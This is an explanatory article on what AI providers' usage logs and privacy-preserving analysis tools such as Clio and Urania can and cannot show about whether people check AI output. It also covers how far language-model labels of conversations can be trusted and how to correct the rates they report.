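# What AI Providers' Usage Logs Can and Cannot Show About Whether People Check AI Output

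## What a provider records and where checking takes place

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, on servers they control. Requests to a model go through these servers, so the company running it (the provider) can keep a record. A usage log is the provider's record of a session. It contains the user's prompts, the model's responses, the times, and any actions taken through the provider's own software. The text written by the user and the model is called the transcript. Many products also collect telemetry, which consists of events that software records automatically, such as a click on "approve" or a count of changed lines.

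Researchers use these logs to study what people do with AI. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used a tool now called Anthropic Insights to analyse millions of interactions. The tool produces statistics from conversations without researchers reading them. It is hard to tell from usage logs whether people check AI output, because the logs mostly end at the response. Downstream checking is anything a person does after a response to find out whether it is right or fit for use, such as reading it, comparing it with sources, editing it, testing it or passing it to a reviewer. Much of this happens in other software, on paper or in someone's head.

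### One contract summary, from prompt to sending

Suppose a purchasing manager has a 40-page contract with a supplier and owes the finance director a one-page summary. The manager pastes the contract into a chat window and asks for a summary of the terms on payment, liability and termination. Once the summary appears, the provider holds the contract, the request, the summary and the time of each. If the manager uses a company account, the employer may be able to get a copy as well. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can export conversation messages and metadata, including messages from chats a user has locked with a PIN.

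The manager copies the summary into a Word document. The provider may learn of the copying if its chat page counts clicks on the copy button, but it cannot track the text after that. Any later record would be in the document software's logs. Microsoft's audit log, which an employer's administrators can search, records when someone accesses, previews, modifies or downloads files on SharePoint and OneDrive. Google logs similar events for files on Drive, including printing. A document stored only on the manager's laptop produces none of these entries.

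Next the manager spends twenty minutes comparing the summary with the contract. Nobody records this step, although it matters most. The audit log may show that the manager accessed the contract, and it has a separate entry for continued access over a period of up to three hours. Those entries could look much the same if the manager had opened the file without reading it.

The comparison shows that the summary gives the notice period as 30 days instead of the contract's 90. The manager corrects the summary in Word. The audit log then gains an entry for a modified file, but Microsoft uses that entry for any change to a document's content or properties, so correcting the notice period produces the same entry as changing the title. To find out that a human caught the mistake, someone would need to compare the model's original response with the edited document.

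If the manager had gone back to the chat and written that the notice period looked wrong, that would have been visible checking, meaning checking that leaves a trace in the usage log. Instead, the provider has a silent session, one whose log contains no trace of checking, whether or not any took place. The log would have been the same if the manager had pasted the summary into an email without looking at it.

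The manager then emails the draft to a colleague in the legal department, who reads it on a phone and calls back to say that the paragraph on liability is misleading. The mail system records that the message was sent and may also record that it was accessed, though Microsoft's log can add that entry when a mail program only synchronises a folder. No system records what the colleague said on the phone, which was the substance of the review. The manager rewrites the paragraph and emails the page to the finance director, and the mail system records that message as well.

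By then the provider's log has recorded nothing for an hour or more. If anyone has a record of the outcome, meaning whether somebody sent, corrected or rejected the work after the session or found it faulty, it is the employer. Recovering the outcome requires linkage, which means joining usage records to a second source about the same people, tasks or products. OpenAI's compliance platform keeps its logs for 30 days, and Microsoft's standard audit log keeps records for 180 days by default, so an employer can look back over a year only if it exported the records before they expired.

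Starting from the finished work does not solve the problem either. *Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) observes that in field experiments the product is often the only evidence researchers have of how someone did a task. The log covers the start of the manager's hour and the sent page shows the end result, but neither records the twenty minutes of comparison.

### How the view changes with the product

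People can use AI models without a chat window. A firm can build a model into its own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Office programs now include assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer or server, as well as answering in text.

| Product | What the provider holds | What others may hold | What drops out of view |
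|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Prompts, responses and times; Microsoft defines the history of its personal Copilot app in these terms | The user's own files and mail | Everything after the response, unless the user returns to the chat |
| Company account | The same | The employer can export messages and metadata, and has its own document and mail logs | Reading, comparison and conversation between colleagues |
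| API | Single requests, with the context that the customer's software sends along | The firm that built the software may log what its users see and do | Whether any human sees the output |
| Assistant inside office software | Prompt and response, with the sources cited | The employer can search an audit record of who used the assistant, when, in which program and on which files | Whether the user read or checked the answer |
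| Coding agent | For the provider's own product, the session from start to finish | The employer's code repository holds reviews, merges and later repairs | Reading of the code on screen, and checks after the session |

Assistants inside office software look like the most promising case for a study of checking, because the same company supplies the assistant and the document program. Microsoft stores the user's prompt and Copilot's response. The separate audit record for Copilot contains identifiers for the messages but not their text. It also identifies the files that the assistant read or changed, so an administrator could in principle match a response with later edits to the same file. But none of the record's common fields shows whether the user read the response. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft warns that the audit log holds only the transcript's identifier,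 and that a separate product attempts to retrieve the text.

Checking is hardest to detect when software calls the model through an API. If the purchasing manager's firm had bought contract software that calls a model in the background, the summary might appear on a lawyer's screen next to the original, with a button to accept or reject it, or it might go straight into a database that determines which contracts are renewed. The provider could receive the same request in both cases. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent which seems to run on its own "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". The company has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, and it cannot tell whether a financial trade that its model orders takes place.

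Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate human involvement from the content of API requests. Of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message), 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found a human where there was none, for instance when a person's message was only material for the software to moderate. But those bounds cover only involvement visible in the request. They leave out review that happens later, inside the customer's software, so the share of actions whose results somebody looks at could be higher or lower than 73%.

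Coding agents leave the fullest record, since approvals, edits and test runs can all take place in the provider's own software. But a lack of written objections does not mean the same thing in every product. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic compared people who had Claude write a blog post or article. The median conversation in chat or in Cowork, its agent for general office work, ran to 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. People who send only one prompt have far fewer chances to object in writing than people who go through 13 rounds. They may still rewrite every paragraph afterwards in another program.

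### Opened, read, understood, verified, used

People often use "human review" to mean any of five things: that someone opened a piece of output, read it, understood it, verified it or used it. One can easily happen without the rest, and the records provide much better evidence for some than for others.

A log entry for an opened file does not prove that anything appeared on a screen. Microsoft states in its guidance that a browser may generate a preview event by fetching a file in advance, and that applications as well as people generate access events. A person who did open the summary may have only seen that it fitted on one page and closed it again.

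A manager can read every word of the summary and still misunderstand it. For example, the summary might say that liability is capped at twelve months' fees, "save for indemnities", and the manager might still believe that the cap always applies.

Understanding a statement is also different from verifying it. The manager understands the sentence "Either party may end the contract on 30 days' notice," but it is wrong, and only comparing it with the contract would reveal the error. Verification can be partial, and a yes-or-no measure would count someone who checked only the three figures in the summary together with someone who checked all twelve statements.

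People may check AI output and then not use it. A manager may find so many mistakes in an AI-drafted page that writing it from scratch is quicker, or a summary may be accurate but the deal it was for falls through. In the first case, human oversight has worked as it should, but a study that starts from finished documents would miss it.

Finally, use is not evidence of any of the other four. The manager can forward a summary unread, and contract software can act on one that no person opened. Researchers can measure use fairly directly, but this limits what they can conclude from it. Lepine and colleagues combined similarity of meaning, overlap of words and matching numbers to estimate how much of a model's output people carried into a financial valuation. On such a measure, a person who checked everything and found nothing to change could score as high as a person who pasted the output without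 looking at it.

Usage logs are best at showing that the model produced an output, which comes before all five. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used a classifier to label the main product of each conversation. It found one, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code, in 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, but the label records only what Claude made.

### Why the share of checked work matters

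Unchecked work can go wrong without anyone noticing. In the Microsoft study *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models made 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professional fields, with every second edit meant to undo the one before. No human corrected the work along the way, and the three best models, all since superseded, lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. A few bad edits caused most of this, so someone who spot-checks one edit may well find nothing wrong. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026), Microsoft Research described the study as a stress test, not a measure of real deployments, many of which include more verification. It also put the average loss for Python code below 1%.

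Laban and colleagues also point out that people who delegate may lack the time or the expertise to review the result. Suppose the purchasing manager has time to check ten summaries a week properly. If the manager goes from requesting twenty a week to requesting two hundred, the share checked falls from half to one in twenty, even though the manager is just as careful as before. The share of delegated work that people still evaluate is therefore a rough sign of whether human oversight keeps pace with delegation. It is only rough because a dinner recipe needs less scrutiny than a contract, and automatic tests can do some of the checking. A falling share would also be no cause for concern if it fell only where errors do little harm.

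Delegation seems to be growing. According to Anthropic, most use of Claude in mid-2025 was conversational, while a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Usage logs are the largest source of data on that change. Anthropic's study of agents used nearly a million tool calls, whereas the survey it linked to usage records in 2026 covered about 9,700 people. The logs are therefore useful for counting how much work people delegate, which is the denominator of the fraction, but they don't contain most of the numerator, the work that people evaluate.

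As Laban and colleagues note, only a handful of organisations have access to interaction logs at scale, and the logs contain private material. Other researchers have to work from the statistics that providers choose to publish.

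## Producing usage statistics without reading conversations

Nobody could read millions of new messages a day, even if privacy were no obstacle, so Anthropic has a model do the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. It sorts a sample of conversations into named groups and counts the conversations in each. Researchers see only the groups' names, descriptions and counts.

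Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside groups wrote their own questions for the tool. The groups were a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations.

### One conversation, step by step

The purchasing manager's session was silent, so no tool could find checking in it. Suppose instead that the manager notices the wrong notice period and returns to the chat. The conversation then has three rounds. In the first, the manager pastes in the contract, and Claude returns a summary with a notice period of 30 days. In the second, the manager writes that clause 14 says 90 days and asks whether the other figures are right, and Claude corrects the summary. In the third, the manager asks for a shorter version. The pipeline determines how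 much of this visible checking appears in a published table.

The conversation first has to be eligible for the sample. The 2024 paper's published results and the 2026 pilot both excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so a conversation on a company account would be left out. This is a serious gap for a study of checking, because the employer may also have records of the outcome. This example therefore assumes that the manager has a personal subscription.

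Tamkin and colleagues drew random samples in two ways. One method draws whole conversations with equal probability. The other draws individual model responses and keeps each conversation's transcript up to the latest response drawn. The manager's conversation contains three responses, so the second method is about three times as likely to pick it as a conversation with only one. But if it draws only the first response, the transcript ends at the faulty summary and omits the correction. The two methods could therefore give different rates of checking for the same traffic.

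A sample also covers a limited period. The paper's main analysis used a million conversations from eight days in October 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic switched its Economic Index from seven-day samples to continuous sampling. This shows daily and hourly patterns, but Anthropic still treats each conversation separately. If the manager had opened a new chat to ask about the notice period, the question would count as a different conversation.

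The tool then answers a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation in the sample. A program answers the simple ones, such as how many messages the user wrote, and a model answers the rest. In the 2024 version, a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each transcript and stated the user's overall request. Its instructions limited the answer to two sentences and prohibited proper nouns, including names and locations. For the manager's conversation, the result might be: "The user asked for a summary of the payment, liability and termination terms in a supply contract."

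By this point the contract, the supplier's name, and the wrong and right figures are gone. The correction may be gone too. One of the sample answers in the model's instructions mentions that a user needed several attempts to get the right answer, so the model might include a similar detail here, but it does not have to.

A researcher has to ask about the correction to be sure of keeping it. A facet such as "Does the user question or correct anything in a response?" should produce a "yes" for this conversation, but that wouldn't show whether the manager had compared all twelve statements with the contract or just happened to remember the notice period. Asking is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

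The tool counts yes-or-no answers and numbers directly, but it has to sort free-text answers first. To do this, it converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The 2024 version used 768 numbers for each summary. These act as coordinates in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. The manager's summary would be near "The user wanted the main clauses of a lease explained" and far from a request for a soup recipe. The software computes the embedding from the summary, not the transcript, so the embedding doesn't capture anything the summary left out.

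The k-means algorithm then divides the points into k clusters, where k is a number that the analyst sets in advance. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average position of its points, and it repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of summary i, and c(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would not show up as a separate cluster.

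Clustering by request puts the manager among people who asked for similar things, whether or not they checked the answers. It also puts each conversation in only one cluster, so if the manager had gone on to ask for help with a job advertisement, one of the two tasks would probably disappear from the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. The borders between clusters are partly arbitrary, and two runs on the same data produce different borders.

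A larger model then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It is given 50 summaries chosen at random from the cluster, and 50 from just outside it to help distinguish the two. If the manager's cluster contains 400 conversations, the chance that the manager's summary is among the 50 is one in eight. The name might be "Summarize and explain commercial contracts". The description would probably mention corrections only if many of the 50 summaries did.

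The tool keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations and enough different accounts, so four hundred conversations from one account would not qualify. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 appendix gives the minimum numbers. The tool drops clusters below either minimum or merges them with others, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

The minimum number of users also applies to combinations of answers. To learn how often people correct contract summaries, a researcher needs the overlap between the contract cluster and the "yes" answers, and the tool withholds that number if the overlap contains too few users. The more narrowly a researcher defines the task, the more likely the tool is to withhold evidence of checking. Readers can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low user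 frustration and 29% with medium, which leaves one conversation with high frustration. In the Economic Index data, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation*, the label "not_classified" covers both conversations withheld for privacy and those the system could not classify, so an outsider cannot tell them apart.

Another model then rates each name and description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tool removes any that contain private information. The remaining clusters go into a hierarchy, where the contract cluster might go under "Analyze legal and business documents". For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description before passing it on. They altered or removed the clusters that described how users got around the company's safeguards, which were fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study.

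The results might then show that users questioned or corrected a response in 36 of the contract cluster's 400 conversations, or 9%. The manager's conversation is one of the 36.

### How OpenAI, Microsoft and Google do it

Other providers also have models read the conversations, but their designs preserve different information. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers, without human review, over conversations from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and from a random control group. Such classifiers detect only what researchers specified beforehand, so they miss uses that nobody thought of, but their counts do not depend on where an algorithm sets cluster boundaries. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and clusters for describing what each category contains.

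In its study, OpenAI could also link records about the same person. It surveyed users through a pop-up in ChatGPT and used an identifier to match the heavy users' answers with the classifier results for their conversations.

An early Microsoft study by Suri and colleagues, cited by Tamkin and colleagues, sorted 80,000 Bing Copilot conversations into 25 broad categories. A later one, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), followed 11,905 individual Copilot users through 812,650 conversations over six months of 2024. Software removed personal details such as email addresses, each user had an anonymised identifier, and every published figure covers more than 200 users. The model GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes, one of thirty subject areas, and whether the user's main task was complete by the end.

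The study found that individuals changed their habits very little, and that new users caused most of the change in the overall figures. Without identifiers, the researchers could not have distinguished changes in individuals' habits from the effect of new users. A similar design could show whether people question responses less often as they get used to a chatbot, but not what they do outside the chat. A task counts as complete if the model did what the user asked, so the manager's first summary might count despite its wrong notice period.

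Google's tool, Urania, follows much the same steps as Anthropic's but adds a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built it on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what a method publishes. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them also contains the manager's conversation. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, in either order, and for every set of possible results E:

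Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the results can depend on one conversation. The term δ is a small extra allowance.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise. It finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations from each cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of around 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description. That model never receives the conversations or their summaries, so it cannot reveal private details from them even if it fails to follow its instructions. The manager's conversation might contribute "contract" and "summary", but the keywords would not show the correction unless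 the list contained a word for it.

Researchers have since developed other methods with this kind of guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) presents one and compares it with Urania, which the paper describes as a differentially private version of Clio.

Google has also used Urania on a large scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sorted these into roughly 800 clusters, left out any with fewer than 50 conversations, and kept ε for all their statistics combined at or below 0.04. Leaving δ aside, this means that including a particular conversation in the data made any given result at most about 4% more likely, since e^0.04 is about 1.04.

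One of the 21 yes-or-no questions in that study identifies users who discard an image and repeat the prompt, and another identifies users who ask for small changes. Both actions suggest that somebody looked at the image. Researchers can therefore count visible checking in large groups even under a formal privacy guarantee. Small groups are harder to measure because noise that hardly affects a count of 30,000 can make a count of 30 unreliable.

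### How strong the privacy claim is

Anthropic Insights has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, and they rely on several layers of protection instead. In their test on 5,000 conversations, a model checked for private information, meaning details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but it could still miss a leak.

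Liu and colleagues object that these protections depend on how well a particular model follows instructions, such as to leave out names. A good result with one version may not hold for the next.

An outside audit in 2026 gives the claim some support. Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters from the pilot studies and two weeks to try to identify users. It also gave the lab $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if needed. The lab did not reidentify anyone, though it recognised one popular open-source tool with high confidence because a cluster description contained wording specific to it. The lab could not connect the tool's use to any person or organisation.

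The audit is good evidence that someone with modest resources would struggle to trace these particular clusters back to people, but it does not establish that the method is safe against every kind of attack. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system and found that such summaries can leak private information. They dispute that the Imperial audit settles the matter.

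Anthropic considered whether attackers could plant conversations to expose another user's, and judged this impractical. The company publishes the sampling window only after a study, so attackers would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Their conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster tight enough to meet the minimums, and get past automated and human review. These are sensible reasons to expect most attempts to fail, but the Imperial lab's audit did not test them because it started from finished clusters.

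After the audit, Anthropic announced that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. The higher minimum should protect users better, but it will hide more of the narrow tasks where researchers might look for signs of checking.

### Why outsiders cannot follow a task to its outcome

Suppose the manager's employer knows that its staff, using personal accounts, had Claude summarise 60 contracts in May, and that four of the summaries went out with a wrong term. It wants to know whether anyone questioned those four in the chat. If Anthropic published a study covering that month, the employer could look up the contract cluster and see that users questioned or corrected a response in 9% of conversations. But the results contain no rows for single conversations, so the employer could not find the ones behind its 60 summaries, including the four with errors, or learn whether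 checking in the chat had prevented errors.

More studies would not solve this. Anthropic draws a separate random sample from a separate period for each one, so a conversation in one study is unlikely to appear in another. The results also contain no user identifiers. A manager might overlook the error in the notice period in May, then return in August to ask how to get out of a contract that turned out to require 90 days' notice. The second conversation shows the outcome of the first, but the published statistics would not link the two.

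Anthropic relies on this separation to protect users. It says the studies use separate samples and periods, so combining them is not an effective way to reidentify people. It also says it would revisit this point if it ever supported research that follows users over time. Outsiders cannot follow a task while the current protection is in place.

Providers are in a better position because they can link conversations to individual users. To link its 2026 survey to usage, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions for each respondent and excluded people with fewer than five. It also runs a different version of Clio for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* A provider could therefore look for later conversations in which users repair the damage from an error they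 missed, and publish only the totals. This method would still miss outcomes that users never mention to the model.

Outside researchers also get fewer chances to improve their questions. Anthropic's staff refine theirs over weeks, but each repeated run for outsiders would have needed another privacy review. The pilot groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

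## Testing whether the model's labels are right

The 9% in the contract example is based on Claude's answers, some of which could be wrong. Claude might miss a correction phrased as a polite question, or count the purchasing manager's request for a shorter version as a correction.

A model classifier is a language model instructed to assign each conversation to a category. To judge one, a reader needs to know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of conversations with visible checking that the classifier labels "yes", and specificity is the share of conversations without visible checking that it labels "no".

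Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be high even when a model misses many of the cases it is meant to find. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes a test in which a GPT model checked chats for signs of dissatisfied users. Its labels were right in 82% of cases, but it found only 48% of the cases of dissatisfaction. The published figures imply that users were dissatisfied in about 30% of cases, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right about 70% of the time.

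### Comparing labels with human readers

The usual way to measure these errors is to have people label a sample of the same conversations. Simple agreement can mislead, because two readers who guess will often match by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

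In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, one researcher labeled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. The researcher and the model agreed in 88% of cases on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. They would have agreed in about 33% of cases by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82.

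The same study also sorted conversations by whether the user was mainly asking, doing or expressing something. The model found 78% of the conversations that the researcher had labelled "Expressing", but the researcher agreed with only 35% of the model's "Expressing" labels, so the model used the label more than twice as often as the researcher did. Many of the wrongly labelled conversations contained some self-disclosure alongside a question or a task. The study treats its figure for "Expressing" as a noisy upper bound.

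Models tend to do better when the text shows the category plainly. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), two people and a model labelled 150 exchanges between students and an AI tutor. For confusion and understanding, kappa between the model and each person ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested a harder distinction. Three people labelled each of 100 messages to a model as collaborative or directive, and their agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa for several readers, was only 0.51. The classifier's kappa against their majority view ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task.

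A label such as "the user disputes a figure in the response" should be closer to the tutoring case, because it applies only if the user writes something. The label "the user reviewed the response carefully" leaves much more to interpretation.

Some categories cannot be observed in a transcript, even when readers agree on the labels. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group's paper from the 2026 pilot, classifies how users engage with Claude's output. One category, "direct use", applies when the user "appears to copy or use AI output directly" without follow-up questions or edits. But a transcript does not record copying, so Claude has to infer it largely from the absence of further messages. A session with no further messages could also fit another category, which covers conversations where engagement "cannot be assessed from the transcript".

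Two readers might label every such session "direct use" because both follow the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, would be high, but neither would know whether the user had copied the text, rewritten it or closed the window. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that users may edit the output after a session ends.

### What the 2024 validation covered

Anthropic tested its tool in two ways before publishing the 2024 paper. First, reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and half were conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful. Tamkin and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate overall, with 93% accurate in the random half and 98% in the flagged half.

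The reviewers also examined 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They judged the titles accurate for 99% of the clusters built from random conversations and 96% of those built from flagged ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Higher in the hierarchy, 97% of the titles were accurate.

For the second test, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad, known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. The tool summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to a topic from the researchers' list of 20. Its matches were 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, it was 84%.

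These are good results for a tool that sorts conversations by topic, but the artificial conversations may have been easier to sort than real ones because Claude wrote each one to fit a topic chosen in advance.

In August 2026 Anthropic cautioned that the paper's accuracy figures came from facets describing the topic of a conversation. The paper had not validated facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic advises against citing the figures to support clusters based on such facets. A label for checking describes what a user did about a response, not the topic of the conversation, so the 94% and 96% figures don't measure the label's sensitivity or specificity.

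Checking is also probably harder to label than a conversation's topic. A whole conversation may be about a contract, while the user's correction of a notice period takes up only one line. The main fault reviewers found in the summaries was that they left out some of the user's requests when a conversation was long and covered several topics. The summaries could omit a short correction too.

In the 2024 paper's one test of judgement, people and Claude each rated the 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for potential harm. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, which means they put the conversations in a similar order. The correlation does not establish how many conversations were harmful, since a model that rated nearly everything a point too high could produce the same figure.

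### What went wrong in the 2026 pilot

The pilot with the Stanford, Oxford and METR groups tested in practice whether people can write reliable questions for conversations they will never read. Anthropic's staff helped put the questions into a form the tool could use, and the groups could revise them once more after the rehearsal on WildChat, whose conversations they could read.

The full runs used conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR received results from Claude Code. The samples left out company accounts, where much of the work that needs checking takes place, so any error rates measured on the samples might not apply to those accounts.

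To prepare, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched in 56% of cases. The researchers then used the disagreements to improve the wording until all the labels on the sampled conversations matched.

That 100% is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those conversations. Even a new set of ten would have been too small to show much. A classifier that is right 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting all ten right. If visible checking occurs in 5% of conversations, ten random conversations also have a 60% chance of containing none, and the test then can't measure how often the classifier detects checking.

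The group then ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread over the available categories. Spread is scored from 0, when every conversation gets the same label, to 1, when all labels are equally common. The question about engagement with output scored 0.80. This test can identify a question that gives nearly every conversation the same label, but it cannot detect wrong labels, because labels assigned at random in equal proportions would score 1. Shao and colleagues say they could not validate their labels on the Claude data and expect a small number of conversations to be misclassified.

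WildChat was also a poor stand-in for Claude traffic, so some questions that had worked in rehearsal later gave misleading results. Its conversations came from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for permission to share their chats. Anthropic (2026) notes that the collection contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that it over-represents highly active users and contains many automated requests built from identical templates. According to *WildFeedback*, most conversations in the original set of one million have only one round. A user who never writes a second message cannot correct a response in the chat, so these conversations offer few examples for testing a label for checking.

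Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because staff strongly suspected that badly phrased instructions had led to misleading cluster descriptions. The company's reviewers could find this problem by reading the descriptions, but a facet that produced plausible descriptions and wrong counts would have been much harder to spot.

METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take without AI. It could test these labels better, by comparing such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. There is no comparable record of which users checked Claude's answers.

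### Forced answers and overstated names

One common cause of misleading results is forced categorisation, where the model must answer a question about every conversation, even those that offer no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's example, the facet is users' attitudes to running. Claude might label someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, on the assumption that readers prefer sedentary activities.

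A facet worded "How did the user verify the response?" would risk the same mistake. If the purchasing manager wrote only "Thanks, that's great," Claude might answer that the user had reviewed the summary and confirmed it was correct. If the facet were worded "How did the user fail to check the response?", Claude might treat the same message as evidence of carelessness.

The label for completed tasks in Hicke and Tomlinson's study had a similar problem. When people read WildChat conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, they found that in many of them the user had no definite task and might have written only "Hi." The researchers now treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete a task was.

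Cluster names can add a second distortion. The naming instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Anthropic says Claude tends to point out problems, even minor ones. Claude may therefore label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". It could likewise name a cluster of people who sent one prompt and left "Accept AI output without verification", although nobody knows what they did next. Anthropic warns against using such names to make strong claims about how common a harm is.

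Cluster sizes also change when the borders between clusters shift. Claude may describe the same behaviour as "asks for a source" in one conversation and "doubts a claim" in another, and the software may then split it between two clusters. A cluster of conversations in which users question answers may therefore fall from 9% of the total in one run to 7% in the next, even if people's behaviour has not changed. Repeating a run on the same data would show roughly how large this random variation is, but it would not reveal a mistake that Claude makes every time.

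### Why most positives can be false

Even a fairly accurate classifier can greatly overstate a rare behaviour. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 conversations contain visible checking, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It finds 40 of the 50 conversations with checking but also wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 as "yes", which gives an estimated rate of 13.5%.

| | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" | Total |
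|---|---|---|---|
| Visible checking | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No visible checking | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate of 5%. About 70% of the "yes" labels are false (95 of 135). The classifier's overall accuracy is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% it would get by labelling every conversation "no".

The false positives outnumber the true ones because there are 19 times as many conversations without checking as with it. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the reported rate, which would still be about 13.5% with 250,000 conversations.

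With these error rates, the classifier overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. Understatement also occurred in *WildFeedback*, where the model missed so many cases that it labelled only about 58% as many as the human readers did.

### Correcting the rate

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The reported rate consists of true positives and false positives:

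observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.035 / 0.70, which is 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for labels produced by language models.

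With the same error rates, the contract cluster's 9% becomes −1.4%, which is impossible for a share. The result is negative because a classifier with a specificity of 0.90 would label about 40 of 400 conversations "yes" even if none of them contained any checking, and the cluster has only 36 "yes" labels. If these error rates are right, the published 9% is not evidence that anyone corrected anything.

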